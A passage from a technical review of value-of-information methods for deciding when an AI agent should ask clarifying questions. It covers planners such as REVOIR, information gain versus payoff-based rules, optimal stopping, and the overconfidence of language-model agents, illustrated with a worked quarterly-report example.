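| Animals and diagnoses | 0.01 | 20 questions per animal, 10 per patient | 14.40 | 14.14 |
| Animals and diagnoses | 0.05 | 10 questions | 8.30 | 9.07 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 3 or 4 questions | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 2 questions | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 90% confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | No questions | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The best alternative differs in almost every row, and a designer would have to find it by trial and error. The value-of-information method needed no such tuning, and it never did much worse than the best alternative in this table.

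However, the paper's overall claims are too strong. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show that it fell short in at least five. Two are in the table above. The others used Gemini 2.5 Flash and include the two highest costs tried on animals and diagnoses. At a cost of 0.10, the method scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for a 50% confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored about zero. An agent with accurate beliefs should do at least as well on average as it would by acting at once, so Gemini probably overestimated the value of its questions.

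The largest reported advantage, 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05, is also uncertain. It is based on a score of 5.01 for the method with Gemini, but another table for the same tasks and cost lists a score of 4.05 and an advantage of 0.26.

Estimating each belief separately may contribute to such errors. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs after the possible answers must average out to the current belief. A language model's estimates may not satisfy this rule, so a question can look valuable only because the estimates are inconsistent. The method can also ask too few questions. On the flight task, when each question cost 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored 0.25 by planning with that cost, but would have scored 0.28 by planning as though each question cost 0.01.

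### Why one confidence threshold cannot fit every task

Many systems ask questions until the model's confidence in its best plan reaches a fixed level. Suppose one question would settle the matter at a cost of c, and a wrong plan would lose L. If the agent's best plan is right with probability p, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c, or p < 1 − c/L.

With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 95% if a mistake loses 1, and below 99.5% if it loses 10. If the penalty rises to 0.5, these thresholds fall to 50% and 95%. A designer who sets one threshold for all tasks in effect assumes that the ratio of penalty to loss never changes. When answers resolve less of the uncertainty, the right threshold also depends on how much the remaining questions could reveal.

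Dong and colleagues illustrate this with one animal game and one diagnosis, both with a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, their value-of-information method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed "alpaca" at 55% confidence. A method that stopped only at 90% confidence made the same guess after 17 questions. The nine extra questions added 0.45 in penalties, while raising the chance of a correct guess from 55% to 90% was worth only 0.35. In the diagnosis, the 90% method stopped after nine questions and chose the wrong disease, while the value-of-information method asked four more and chose the right one.

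This pair of cases is not typical of GPT-4.1's results. At a cost of 0.05, the value-of-information method asked an average of 11.5 questions per animal and guessed correctly 74% of the time, compared with 8.5 questions and 59% under the 90% threshold. So the method's advantage there did not come from stopping early on a low-stakes task.

### When the user can correct the result

An agent's first attempt is often not final. If a manager can send back a wrong report, the agent can also get information by delivering its best guess. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner called REVOIR that accounts for this.

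REVOIR describes each reading in a sentence. In its question-answering version, a language model proposes five readings and scores each from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives a probability, so scores of 8, 6, 4, 1 and 1 become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. This short weighted list, called a *particle belief*, stands in for the full range of things the user might mean.

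The planner then compares two values. The value of acting is

(expected reward now − cost of acting) + P(correction) × (expected reward after a correction − cost of the correction).

The value of asking a question is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the cost of the question and the answer. REVOIR estimates this value for five candidate questions by simulating one answer under each interpretation of the task. It asks the best question if doing so has a higher value than acting immediately, and otherwise it acts.

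For the quarterly report, suppose a question and a correction each cost 1. If the first version is final, acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should ask. If the manager can correct it, acting is worth

8.5 + 0.15 × (10 − 1) = 9.85,

and the agent should deliver the fiscal version. A question always costs 1, but the manager has to make a correction only 15% of the time.

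This assumes that a wrong report does no harm before the manager corrects it. If the report causes a loss of h, acting first has an expected loss of 0.15 × (1 + h), and the agent should ask first if h is above about 5.7.

For every answer, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely reading, here 0.15. This is right if the agent's answer satisfies only that reading, but too high if it satisfies other readings too, as when the agent prepares both versions of the report.

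### How REVOIR performed

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. Messages within a word budget carried no penalty, and longer ones carried a penalty that rose to 1 at twice the budget. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

The table shows results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The information-gain version has the same belief and word budget as REVOIR, but it rewards certainty about the reading instead of a good answer. The entropy-threshold method stops when the belief is certain enough, however much questioning that takes. ReAct is a standard prompting method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

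| Method | Questions if the answer is final | Score | Questions if the user can correct it | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| Information gain, same budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

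REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it, while the three other methods that ask questions asked more. The scores differ little, and ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR at this budget. REVOIR's main advantage here is that it requires less from the user. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it also scored higher than ReAct in both settings.

The benefit of waiting for corrections depends on how the simulated user behaves. In a small check, human judges agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore correct the agent less often, which would reduce the burden of acting first but leave some mistakes uncorrected.

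The second test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started to cook. Given examples of users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0% of preferences for new users and 58.8% for users in the examples. A policy fine-tuned for the task reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

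Much of this gain in satisfaction seems to come from inferring preferences from examples, while the value-of-information rule reduced the number of questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asks by about 6 points, and asking less can't by itself reveal more about the user. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% to 51.5% of preferences, about the same as the always-asking agent, with one eleventh of the questions. The penalty per question was only 0.0005 in this test, so REVOIR kept asking as long as it expected an answer to raise satisfaction by more than 0.05 percentage points.

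Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning leads a model to ask when it should. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini on the ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Scores improved slightly and unevenly with more effort, and at every level above "low" the model asked the user very few questions. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the question.

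Asking less can also work. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly with more than minimal reasoning than when it used any of the methods that asked questions. It tended to list several possible answers, such as the actors from four versions of the film. This was safe because the scoring didn't penalise long answers, and it resembles preparing both versions of the report.

### Information that changes no plan

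Information gain is the main alternative to value of information for choosing questions. It measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the agent's belief. Computing it doesn't require the agent to plan or to know any payoffs, so it can favour questions whose answers wouldn't affect what the agent should do.

Suppose the agent doesn't know which of eight equally likely departments will read the quarterly report, but would write the same report for any of them. Asking which department it is would remove 3 bits of uncertainty without improving the report. Asking whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters has a value of 1.5, although it would remove only 0.61 bits. An agent that maximises information gain asks about the department first.

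Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of value of information. The two are equal if the agent's payoff is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reading. So information gain is the right measure for an agent whose only task is to report accurate beliefs. For other tasks it is a proxy, and its quality depends on how reliably more accurate beliefs lead to better plans.

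In the experiments, the information-gain version kept asking questions after its answers had stopped improving. With the largest word budget and a final answer, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. When the user could make corrections, the information-gain version's best score was higher than REVOIR's, 0.577 against 0.569, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections instead of 3.6.

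An earlier comparison, *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011), also had mixed results. Its agent moved around a grid of 441 squares. The agent knew how its moves worked but not which regions the operator wanted it to reach or avoid, and it could ask what the operator would do in any square. One method chose questions by Expected Myopic Gain. The other, *active sampling*, asked about the square where the agent was most uncertain of the operator's choice.

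Expected Myopic Gain did best on the first question at every discount factor, as the theory predicts. With a discount factor of 0.2, where only the next few steps matter, active sampling did no better than random questions because it asked about distant squares that had almost no effect on the payoff. With a discount factor of 0.999, Expected Myopic Gain again did better because its questions focused on the region where the agent would eventually settle.

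With a discount factor of 0.99, however, active sampling was better after the fourth and fifth questions. Cohn and colleagues point out that both methods look only one question ahead, so the questions active sampling chooses can be better in combination.

Information gain can also work well when learning the user's goal is most of the task. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions for other agents in the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. The reward for each question was the increase, after a simulated answer, in the log probability that the model assigned to the customer's true goal, and the reward for not asking was zero.

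Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps in total. But most failures had causes other than vague instructions. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and only 18.0% with full instructions from the start.

The reward doesn't include a penalty for taking the customer's time. The model learns to stay silent because an irrelevant exchange can lower the probability it gives to the true goal. In a separate test, success rose from about 15% to over 21% as Deng and colleagues allowed more questions, and then levelled off or fell. For an ideal Bayesian agent, a free answer can never lower the expected payoff, but a language model can lose track of its task in a long conversation, so a question may reduce its chance of success even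 if the user doesn't mind answering.

### Putting a price on a bit

An agent that chooses questions by information gain still has to decide when to stop asking. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proposes a stopping rule for a robot that learns what a person wants. The person first demonstrates the task and then chooses between paths that the robot shows. The robot stops when another answer would no longer be useful enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking, such as the person's response time.

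Information gain is measured in bits, but asking takes minutes or money. Choosing between two paths provides at most one bit. To subtract the time or money from the gain, the designer has to decide how much a bit is worth, and no single value is right. The table shows the value per bit in the report example.

| Query | Belief in "fiscal" | Information gain (bits) | Value of information | Value per bit |
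|---|---|---|---|---|
| One old file | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| The manager's answer | 0.85 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The manager's answer | 0.5 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |
| One old file | 0.5 | 0.28 | 3 | 10.8 |

Suppose each query costs 2 and the agent can make only one. If the manager is away, an undecided agent should open an old file, which is worth 3. If the manager is available, an agent with a belief of 0.85 should not ask, because the answer is worth only 1.5. But the manager's answer provides more bits than the file, so any value per bit high enough to justify opening the file would also make the more confident agent ask the manager.

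The right conversion rate between bits and payoff also changes with the stakes. If every payoff in the example doubled, each query would be worth twice as much but provide the same number of bits. A designer could set a new rate for each task, but would then have to know how much each answer would improve the agent's plans, which is what value of information measures.

Planners of either kind also need a realistic model of how people answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that knows only that its passenger wants to merge somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better would halve the range if the passenger could answer accurately, but few people can tell these speeds apart, so the answer would be nearly random. Their robot therefore accounts for the person's ability to answer and looks for questions that are both informative and easy.

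## One decision under each rule

The rules described above can lead to different decisions about a single quarterly report. Suppose again that the agent gives the fiscal reading a probability of 0.85, can prepare only one version, and can open old files that point to the true reading 80% of the time. The table shows what the agent does under four rules, with its expected payoff after query costs in brackets. In the last column, ten reports share one convention and are all due at the same time.

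| Rule | One report, c = 0.3 | One report, c = 0.6 | Ten reports, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rule | Acts at once (8.50) | Acts at once (8.50) | Acts at once (85.0) |
| Query while expected regret is above c | Queries (8.76) | Queries (8.35) | Queries (96.4) |
| Optimal stopping | Queries (8.98) | Acts at once (8.50) | Queries (96.6) |
| Query until minimax regret is below 10 | Never stops | Never stops | Never stops |

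An agent using the one-step rule never opens a file, because no single result would change its plan. Under this rule, each file is worth 0, and opening it costs 0.3 or 0.6.

An agent that queries whenever its expected regret exceeds the query cost will start reading at either cost, because its expected regret is initially 1.5. But 1.5 is the value of certainty, and one file is worth much less. With c = 0.3, the agent keeps reading after a first "fiscal" file because its expected regret is still 0.42. It opens 3.71 files on average, compared with 2.08 under the best rule. With c = 0.6, it would do better to open no files. Comparing expected regret with the query cost is correct when the query is a question to the manager that settles the matter.

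Minimax regret stays at 10 however many files the agent opens, because no file rules out either reading. If its tolerance is 10 or more, the agent acts at once, with no reason to prefer one version to the other. It could avoid this by comparing complete strategies before opening any files. If it opens one file and follows the result, it is wrong 20% of the time under either reading, so its worst-case expected regret is 2, plus the cost of opening the file.

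### Two files that are worth something only together

Two files change the plan if both point to calendar quarters. The probability that this happens and the fiscal reading is true is 0.85 × 0.2² = 0.034. The probability that it happens and the calendar reading is true is 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096. Switching plans loses 10 in the first case and gains 10 in the second, so the two files are worth

10 × (0.096 − 0.034) = 0.62.

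With c = 0.3, two files cost 0.6 and barely pay for themselves. But the agent needs the second file only if the first points to "calendar", which has a probability of 0.29. The expected cost is then 1.29c, and the pair is worthwhile whenever

c < 0.62 / 1.29 ≈ 0.48.

With c = 0.3 the net gain is 0.23, about half of what the agent gains if it can open as many files as it likes. With c = 0.6 the pair has an expected cost of 0.77. Longer searches don't help, since even the best one breaks even when c is about 0.56.

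With ten reports, the stakes are ten times as high, but the cost of reading a file is the same. The pair is now worth 6.2 and costs at most 1.2. The rule that minimises Bayesian regret plus query costs is to read until "fiscal" files lead by two or "calendar" files lead by five. This takes about four files on average and raises the total payoff from 85 to 96.6.

The one-step agent still acts at once, because ten times zero is zero, and it now loses 11.6. The agent that looks at expected regret loses only 0.2, because a few unnecessary files hardly matter when so much is at stake. But if the manager would correct the first report before the others were due, only one report would be at stake, and an agent facing a cost of 0.6 should deliver its best guess.

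### Value of information is not submodular

A function F that assigns a value to each set of observations is *submodular* if an observation x never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. For every set A contained in a set B that doesn't include x,

F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B).

This condition is a precise form of diminishing returns. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives the example of a sensor network, where a new reading helps more if few sensors have reported. The old files don't meet the condition, because the second file adds nothing on its own but adds 0.62 after the first.

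Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that value of information is not submodular in general. In their proof, an agent has to label an item as one of two equally likely types, or leave it unlabelled. A correct label is worth 1, a wrong one −3 and no label 0. Each of two independent signals is right three quarters of the time. An agent that follows one signal expects

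¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0,

which is no better than leaving the item unlabelled. If it labels the item only when both signals agree, it expects

(¾)² × 1 − (¼)² × 3 = 6/16.

This agent starts undecided and the agent with the report starts fairly sure, but both need more than one observation before they have a good reason to change what they do.

The first old file reduces entropy by 0.147 bits on average, and the second reduces it by 0.112. An agent that measures information in bits therefore sees diminishing returns, even though the second file adds more payoff value than the first.

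The distinction matters because greedy selection has a guarantee for submodular functions. Suppose the agent can make a fixed number of observations and always adds the one with the largest immediate gain. If F is submodular, non-decreasing and starts at zero, the chosen set is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as much as the best possible set. Krause and Guestrin credit this theorem to Nemhauser and colleagues. No such guarantee covers value of information, and the one-step agent with the files gets none of the available gain.

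Finding the best set of observations exactly can be hard. Krause and Guestrin show that just computing the value of a given set is as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, even when the observations are independent given the true state. Their construction also rules out an efficient approximation within any fixed factor, unless P = NP. This problem doesn't arise with identical files, because the agent only has to count them. Krause and Guestrin also give an efficient exact method for unknowns that form a chain, such as the temperature in a room at successive hours.

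### Whether a little information has any value

Economists have a related debate about the value of very small amounts of information. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that the first small amount may be worth nothing, in which case returns don't diminish from the start. A graph of value against quantity is then not *concave*, because its slope rises at some point.

The old files show the effect if we vary their accuracy. A "calendar" result changes the plan only if the file is right more than 85% of the time. With accuracy q, a single file is therefore worth

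10 × max(0, q − 0.85).

Improving the files from 50% to 85% accuracy adds nothing to the value of the first one, and every further percentage point adds 0.1.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. He measures it by how far the answers move the agent's belief on average, for example by the expected fall in entropy. For each quantity, he picks the kind of information most useful for the decision. The resulting value is concave in quantity, and its slope at zero is strictly positive as long as the agent has at least two plans worth considering.

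His proof mixes two sources of information by tossing a coin to decide which one to use. In the simplest version, the mixture's quantity and value are both averages of those of the two sources. The best information of that average quantity must be worth at least as much as the mixture, so the graph of value against quantity can't fall below the straight line between the two sources' points.

Suppose the manager reveals the convention 1% of the time and otherwise says nothing. This source provides 0.006 bits on average and is worth 0.015, whereas one old file is worth nothing even though it provides 24 times as many bits.

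Whitmeyer also considers an agent that gets the least useful information of each quantity. If there are finitely many states and finitely many useful plans, the first small amount is then worthless for almost every starting belief. He finds that concavity holds again when the agent plans for the worst prior in a given set and gets the most useful information of each quantity.

So Whitmeyer doesn't contradict Radner and Stiglitz, because an agent can't always choose its information so well. It can word a question to the manager so that the answer bears on the plan, but it has to take the old files as they are. Even with the files, it could decide at random whether to carry out a whole search. A 1% chance of a worthwhile search takes little effort on average and has a positive value. An agent following the one-step rule misses this because it considers only one file at a time.

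### When looking one step ahead is enough

The one-step rule is exact in what Chow and Robbins called the *monotone case* in 1961. A stopping problem is monotone if, once a single further query is not worth making, that remains true at every later stage, whatever the answers are.

To see why this is enough, let gₙ be the value of one more query after n answers, minus its cost. If a stopping rule makes N queries, its expected net payoff is

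V(b₀) + E[g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{N−1}],

where b₀ is the initial belief. Each term is the expected change in the agent's position from one more query, so the terms add up to the total change. In the monotone case, all the positive terms come first. The one-step rule collects every one of them and then stops, so no other rule can have a higher sum. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) uses this kind of argument and notes that the same rule is then optimal for every deadline.

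With the old files, the signs are in the wrong order. With c = 0.3, the first term is −0.3. If the first file points to "calendar", the next term is 2.14 − 0.3 = 1.84, because the agent is now close to undecided. The agent has to accept a small expected loss to have a 29% chance of reaching the gain:

−0.3 + 0.29 × 1.84 ≈ 0.23.

The proof needs some care when there is no limit on the number of queries. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, gives an example in which stopping after n steps gives a reward of 1/(n + 1) but never stopping gives 2. Stopping one step later always gives a smaller reward, so the one-step rule stops immediately with 1. Such cases can't arise for the agent with the report, since its payoffs lie between 0 and 10 and every query has the same positive cost.

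*PROSE* (2026), which studies how devices in an unreliable network choose others to learn from, gives a simple sufficient condition, which is that the expected improvement from each further step never rises and the cost of each step never falls. The repeated search of records met this condition because each failure made the next success less likely. A single question that settles everything also meets it if no other query is available, because the answer leaves nothing to learn.

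Most problems don't qualify, according to *A General Method for Finding the Optimal Threshold in Discrete Time* (2017). Learning is one common reason. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (Ano, 2026) studies an agent that watches a series of trials and tries to stop on the last success. If the agent has to learn the probability of success as it goes, the problem is generally no longer monotone, and solving it requires backward induction. Ano also gives an example in which a problem is monotone for an agent that may stop once, but the one-step rule fails when the agent may stop and collect a reward more than once.

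### A one-step rule for expensive trials

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows that two approaches to Bayesian optimisation, the search for a system's best setting, lead to the same stopping condition.

Weitzman's rule gives each untried setting a reservation value g, the value at which the expected improvement from a trial equals its cost c. The agent stops when its best result so far, y, is at least as high as every untried setting's reservation value. Under the one-step lookahead rule, the agent stops when no untried setting has an expected improvement over y that exceeds its cost.

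The two conditions agree because expected improvement falls as y rises. So if v is the unknown result of a trial, y ≥ g exactly when

E[max(0, v − y)] ≤ c.

The archive that held a template worth 12 with probability 0.25 and cost 1 to search had a reservation value of 8. An agent that already has a template worth 7 should search it under the first test, because 7 is below 8, and under the second, because the expected gain of 0.25 × (12 − 7) = 1.25 is more than the cost of 1.

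When the boxes are unrelated, the problem is monotone, because the room for improvement can only shrink as the best result so far improves. In most tuning problems, each trial also gives information about similar settings, which changes their reservation values. The two conditions still agree, but neither is guaranteed to be optimal.

They do guarantee that the algorithm doesn't overspend. If it also uses one of the two approaches to choose its trials, every trial after the first has an expected improvement at least as large as its cost, so the expected total of final regret and trial costs is no higher than if the algorithm had stopped after the first trial. If every trial has at least some minimum cost, then for any chosen probability below 1, it is also possible to calculate a number of trials within which the algorithm will stop with that probability.

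This protects against searching too long, but not against stopping too early. An agent that writes the report without opening a file meets the same standard but loses 0.48 when c = 0.3.

Xie and colleagues tested the rule against six others. On simulated functions of eight variables, its results were close to those of an algorithm that knew in hindsight when to stop. They then used LCBench, a collection of recorded training runs with different model settings on 35 datasets. The rule was among the best three on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on how the algorithm chose its trials and how heavily time counted. It came first on at most 40% of them. In a separate test on neural network design, two rules of thumb did better on two of three datasets.

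The rule also needed safeguards against stopping too early. Xie and colleagues didn't let any method stop during an initial period, 20 trials in their main experiments, because the model of the system was still unstable. For the functions of eight variables, they also averaged the stopping signal over 20 trials. Waiting this long is reasonable for automated tuning, but few users would answer 20 questions while an agent's estimates stabilized.

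### Looking further ahead

The simplest way to fix the one-step rule is to consider more than one query at a time. The agent can estimate the value of a *batch*, a fixed number of files to read before deciding, or look several steps ahead and allow for stopping after any answer. For the agent with a belief of 0.85, the highest cost at which opening the first file is worthwhile depends on the method.

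| Method | Opens the first file if c is below |
|---|---|
| One step ahead | Never opens it |
| Best fixed batch (two files) | 0.310 |
| Two steps ahead | 0.481 |
| Three steps ahead | 0.493 |
| Four steps ahead | 0.545 |
| No limit | 0.556 |

Batches do worse than lookahead here because they count the cost of files the agent often would not need. Looking further ahead gives a better answer, but the computation grows exponentially, so the language-model planners described earlier consider only the next question.

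The agent doesn't always have to look far ahead. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* points out that querying is optimal whenever looking ahead any number of steps reveals a plan that beats stopping. A limited lookahead can therefore err only by stopping too early. The agent can use the one-step rule until it would stop, then check two steps ahead, and then three.

Even so, looking a fixed number of steps ahead can miss a valuable search. In an example from Ferguson's chapter, a statistician estimates how often a rare event occurs and pays for each observation. A rule that looks only one or two observations ahead stops at once, but it is better to make one observation and then 40 more if it shows an event. The chance of an event on the first observation is only about 1%, but an event would make the true rate so uncertain that many more observations would be worthwhile. The chapter's *two-timer*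 rule finds this plan by checking pairs of future stopping times, without working through everything in between.

*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2009) studies an agent that must pick one of several items and can first take noisy measurements of them. Under its "blinkered" method, the agent considers batches of any number of measurements, all of the same item. It finds the best batch, makes only one measurement from it, and then recalculates. For normally distributed values, the computation grows only in proportion to the largest number of measurements allowed.

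Recalculating after each result makes up for much of the weakness of batches. With c = 0.3, an agent using this method on the old files would value its first batch at only 0.02 after costs. It would still open one file, then stop or continue depending on the result. Its expected payoff would be 8.97, compared with 8.98 under the best rule.

In Tolpin and Shimony's simulations, where utilities ran from 0 to 1, the one-step rule's regret was higher than the blinkered method's by an average of 0.15 with two items and 0.27 with four. Considering every possible set of measurements was only slightly better than the blinkered method, although the computation grows exponentially. When the items' values were strongly enough related, it was better to consider batches with at most one measurement of each item, since measurements of different items could then support each other. An agent that needs to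 combine evidence from several kinds of records may have the same problem.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, first presented in 1991, propose a method for medical diagnosis with many different tests:

1. Calculate the net value of each test on its own. If any is positive, do the test with the highest value.
2. Otherwise, rank the tests by their net values and calculate the net value of doing the first two together, then the first three, and so on.
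3. If any of these groups has a positive net value, do the first test and start again. If none does, stop and act.

With n tests, the agent must value at most n groups instead of every possible sequence. But a group of m yes-or-no tests still has 2ᵐ possible sets of results, over a billion for 30 tests. Heckerman and colleagues use a normal approximation to avoid listing them all. If the results are independent given the diagnosis, each one adds an amount to the logarithm of the odds. The sum of many such amounts is approximately normal, so the agent needs only the sum's mean and variance under each diagnosis.

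For six old files, this approximation gives a value of 1.27, close to the exact 1.21. For two files, it gives 0.59 instead of 0.62. When c = 0.3, two files cost 0.60, so this error would make the agent wrongly decide not to start. Heckerman and colleagues suggest calculating the value directly for small groups, which avoids the error.

The ranking is a more serious weakness. If every test is worthless on its own, the net values depend only on the costs, so the rule ranks the lowest-cost tests first even if they reveal almost nothing. Krause and Guestrin note that this way of choosing tests has no guarantee. Tolpin and Shimony say it may not help at all in their problem, because it always starts with the item that looks best one step ahead.

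Whether an agent needs any of these repairs depends on its sources. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of a diagnostic system for congenital heart disease in which looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce accuracy. They also cite a proof that the one-step rule is optimal under certain conditions when each hypothesis determines the test results exactly. An agent that can get clear answers from its user is closer to that situation than one that must infer the user's intentions from old files.

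## Errors in beliefs and costs

So far we have assumed that the agent with the quarterly report is right to start with a belief of 0.85 in the fiscal reading. A real agent takes such numbers from a language model's estimate, a handful of past cases or a guess. If it overstates its belief, it stops asking too soon. If it left the true reading off its list, asking about the other readings won't reveal it.

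### Stating 0.97 when 0.85 is right

Suppose 85% of managers like this one want fiscal quarters, but the agent states a belief of 0.97. It then calculates its expected regret as 0.3 instead of 1.5. The last column of the table gives the average payoff the agent loses as a result.

| Choice | With a belief of 0.85 | With a belief of 0.97 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old files at 0.3 each | Opens 2.08 on average | Acts at once | 0.48 |
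| Old files at 0.1 each | Opens 3.71 on average | Opens 2.48 on average | 0.13 |
| A question to the manager at 0.5 | Asks | Acts at once | 1.00 |
| A meeting at 6, for five reports | Holds the meeting | Acts at once | 1.50 |

The error affects every rule that uses the belief, so only a minimax regret rule that ignores probabilities avoids it. An agent that queries while its expected regret exceeds the query cost also acts at once in the first row, because both are 0.3. In the last row, the overconfident agent would require at least 21 reports before calling the meeting, although five are enough.

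In the second row, where files are easy to open, the overconfident agent still looks, but after one "fiscal" file it puts the probability of "fiscal" at 0.992 and stops. The correct probability is 0.958, which makes another file worth opening. If the files point to "calendar" instead, the agent searches for too long, switching only when "calendar" files lead by six, although a lead of four is enough.

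Too little confidence loses less in this example. An agent that states 0.7 opens 3.4 files on average at 0.3 each and loses 0.21. Errors about the cost have similar effects. An agent that believes each file costs 0.6 when it costs 0.3 acts at once and loses 0.48, while one that believes it costs 0.1 opens too many and loses 0.21. Since only the ratio of cost to stakes matters, the agent would make the same two mistakes if it believed the report was worth 5 or 30, respectively, instead of 10.

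Overconfidence can also build up during the search. Suppose all the old files are copies of one original, so each repeats the first result, but the agent treats them as independent. If the first file shows "calendar", the agent opens three more, sees "calendar" each time, and switches plans with a belief of 0.02 in the fiscal reading, when the correct belief is still 0.59. If each file costs 0.3 to open, the agent's average payoff is 7.44, below the 8.50 it would have earned by opening none.

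### How overconfident agents are

There is good evidence that language-model agents overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models attempt 100 software repairs and then estimate the probability that each finished repair was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73% when 35% of repairs were correct. Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% when 22% were correct, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% when 27% were correct. The methods in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) had the same bias. Training on human feedback may be one cause. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a study which found that such training can make a model's self-reports more overconfident.

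A designer with past results can correct the level of these estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction cut the average gap between stated and actual success rates to 0.01, while telling the model to look for bugs cut it only from 0.42 to 0.30.

The correction can't add information that the estimates lack. Given one correct and one faulty repair, GPT-5.2-Codex rated the correct one higher about 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After correction, an agent may therefore state nearly the same probability for every task, in which case it will know how often it fails but not when to ask. These estimates also concern whether a repair works, not what the user wanted, and newer models may do better.

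### A reading that is not on the list

A reading that the agent never listed has a probability of zero, and no answer can raise it.

Suppose the manager means the latest three months, not a fiscal or calendar quarter, and the old files look fiscal or calendar equally often. With each file costing 0.3 to open, the agent follows its usual rule and stops when "fiscal" files lead by one or "calendar" files lead by four. It opens four files on average and ends up at least 95.8% sure of a wrong version, which is the fiscal one in four cases out of five. In half of all cases the first file looks fiscal, so the agent stops there and sees nothing odd.

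The problem is well known in robotics. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is right, but not whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot check how well its hypotheses explain what the person does, and use the person's input accordingly. The agent with the files could do something similar, but it would need a reason to open as many as ten. If it opened ten and found five of each kind, it could calculate that such an even split has a probability of only 2.6% under either reading, and suspect that its list of readings is wrong.

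The agent could instead assign some probability to readings it hasn't listed. If it assigns 0.80 to fiscal, 0.15 to calendar and 0.05 to anything else, asking the manager to choose only between the two listed readings is worth 1.5. An open question is worth 2 if the agent can act on whatever the manager says.

Planners such as REVOIR, which get their list from a language model, are exposed to this error. The *HypoSpace* (2025) benchmark tests whether models can list every hypothesis consistent with some observations, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only 60–70% of the full set. Their answers were mostly valid but repetitive, so asking for a longer list may produce more versions of the same few ideas.

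### When to hand over to a stronger model

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, ties the damage from a wrong belief to a formula. In this single-author preprint from August 2026, a small language model writes an answer step by step and can hand the task to a stronger one at any point. Its belief b is the probability that its own finished answer would be correct, which it updates from signals such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words. The model has these quantities:

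- κ, the cost of each step by the small model
- γ, the cost of handing over
- L, the loss from a wrong final answer
- q, the probability that the stronger model is right

With t of T steps done, handing over has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L. Finishing alone has an expected cost of (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. The small model should therefore prefer handing over to finishing when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

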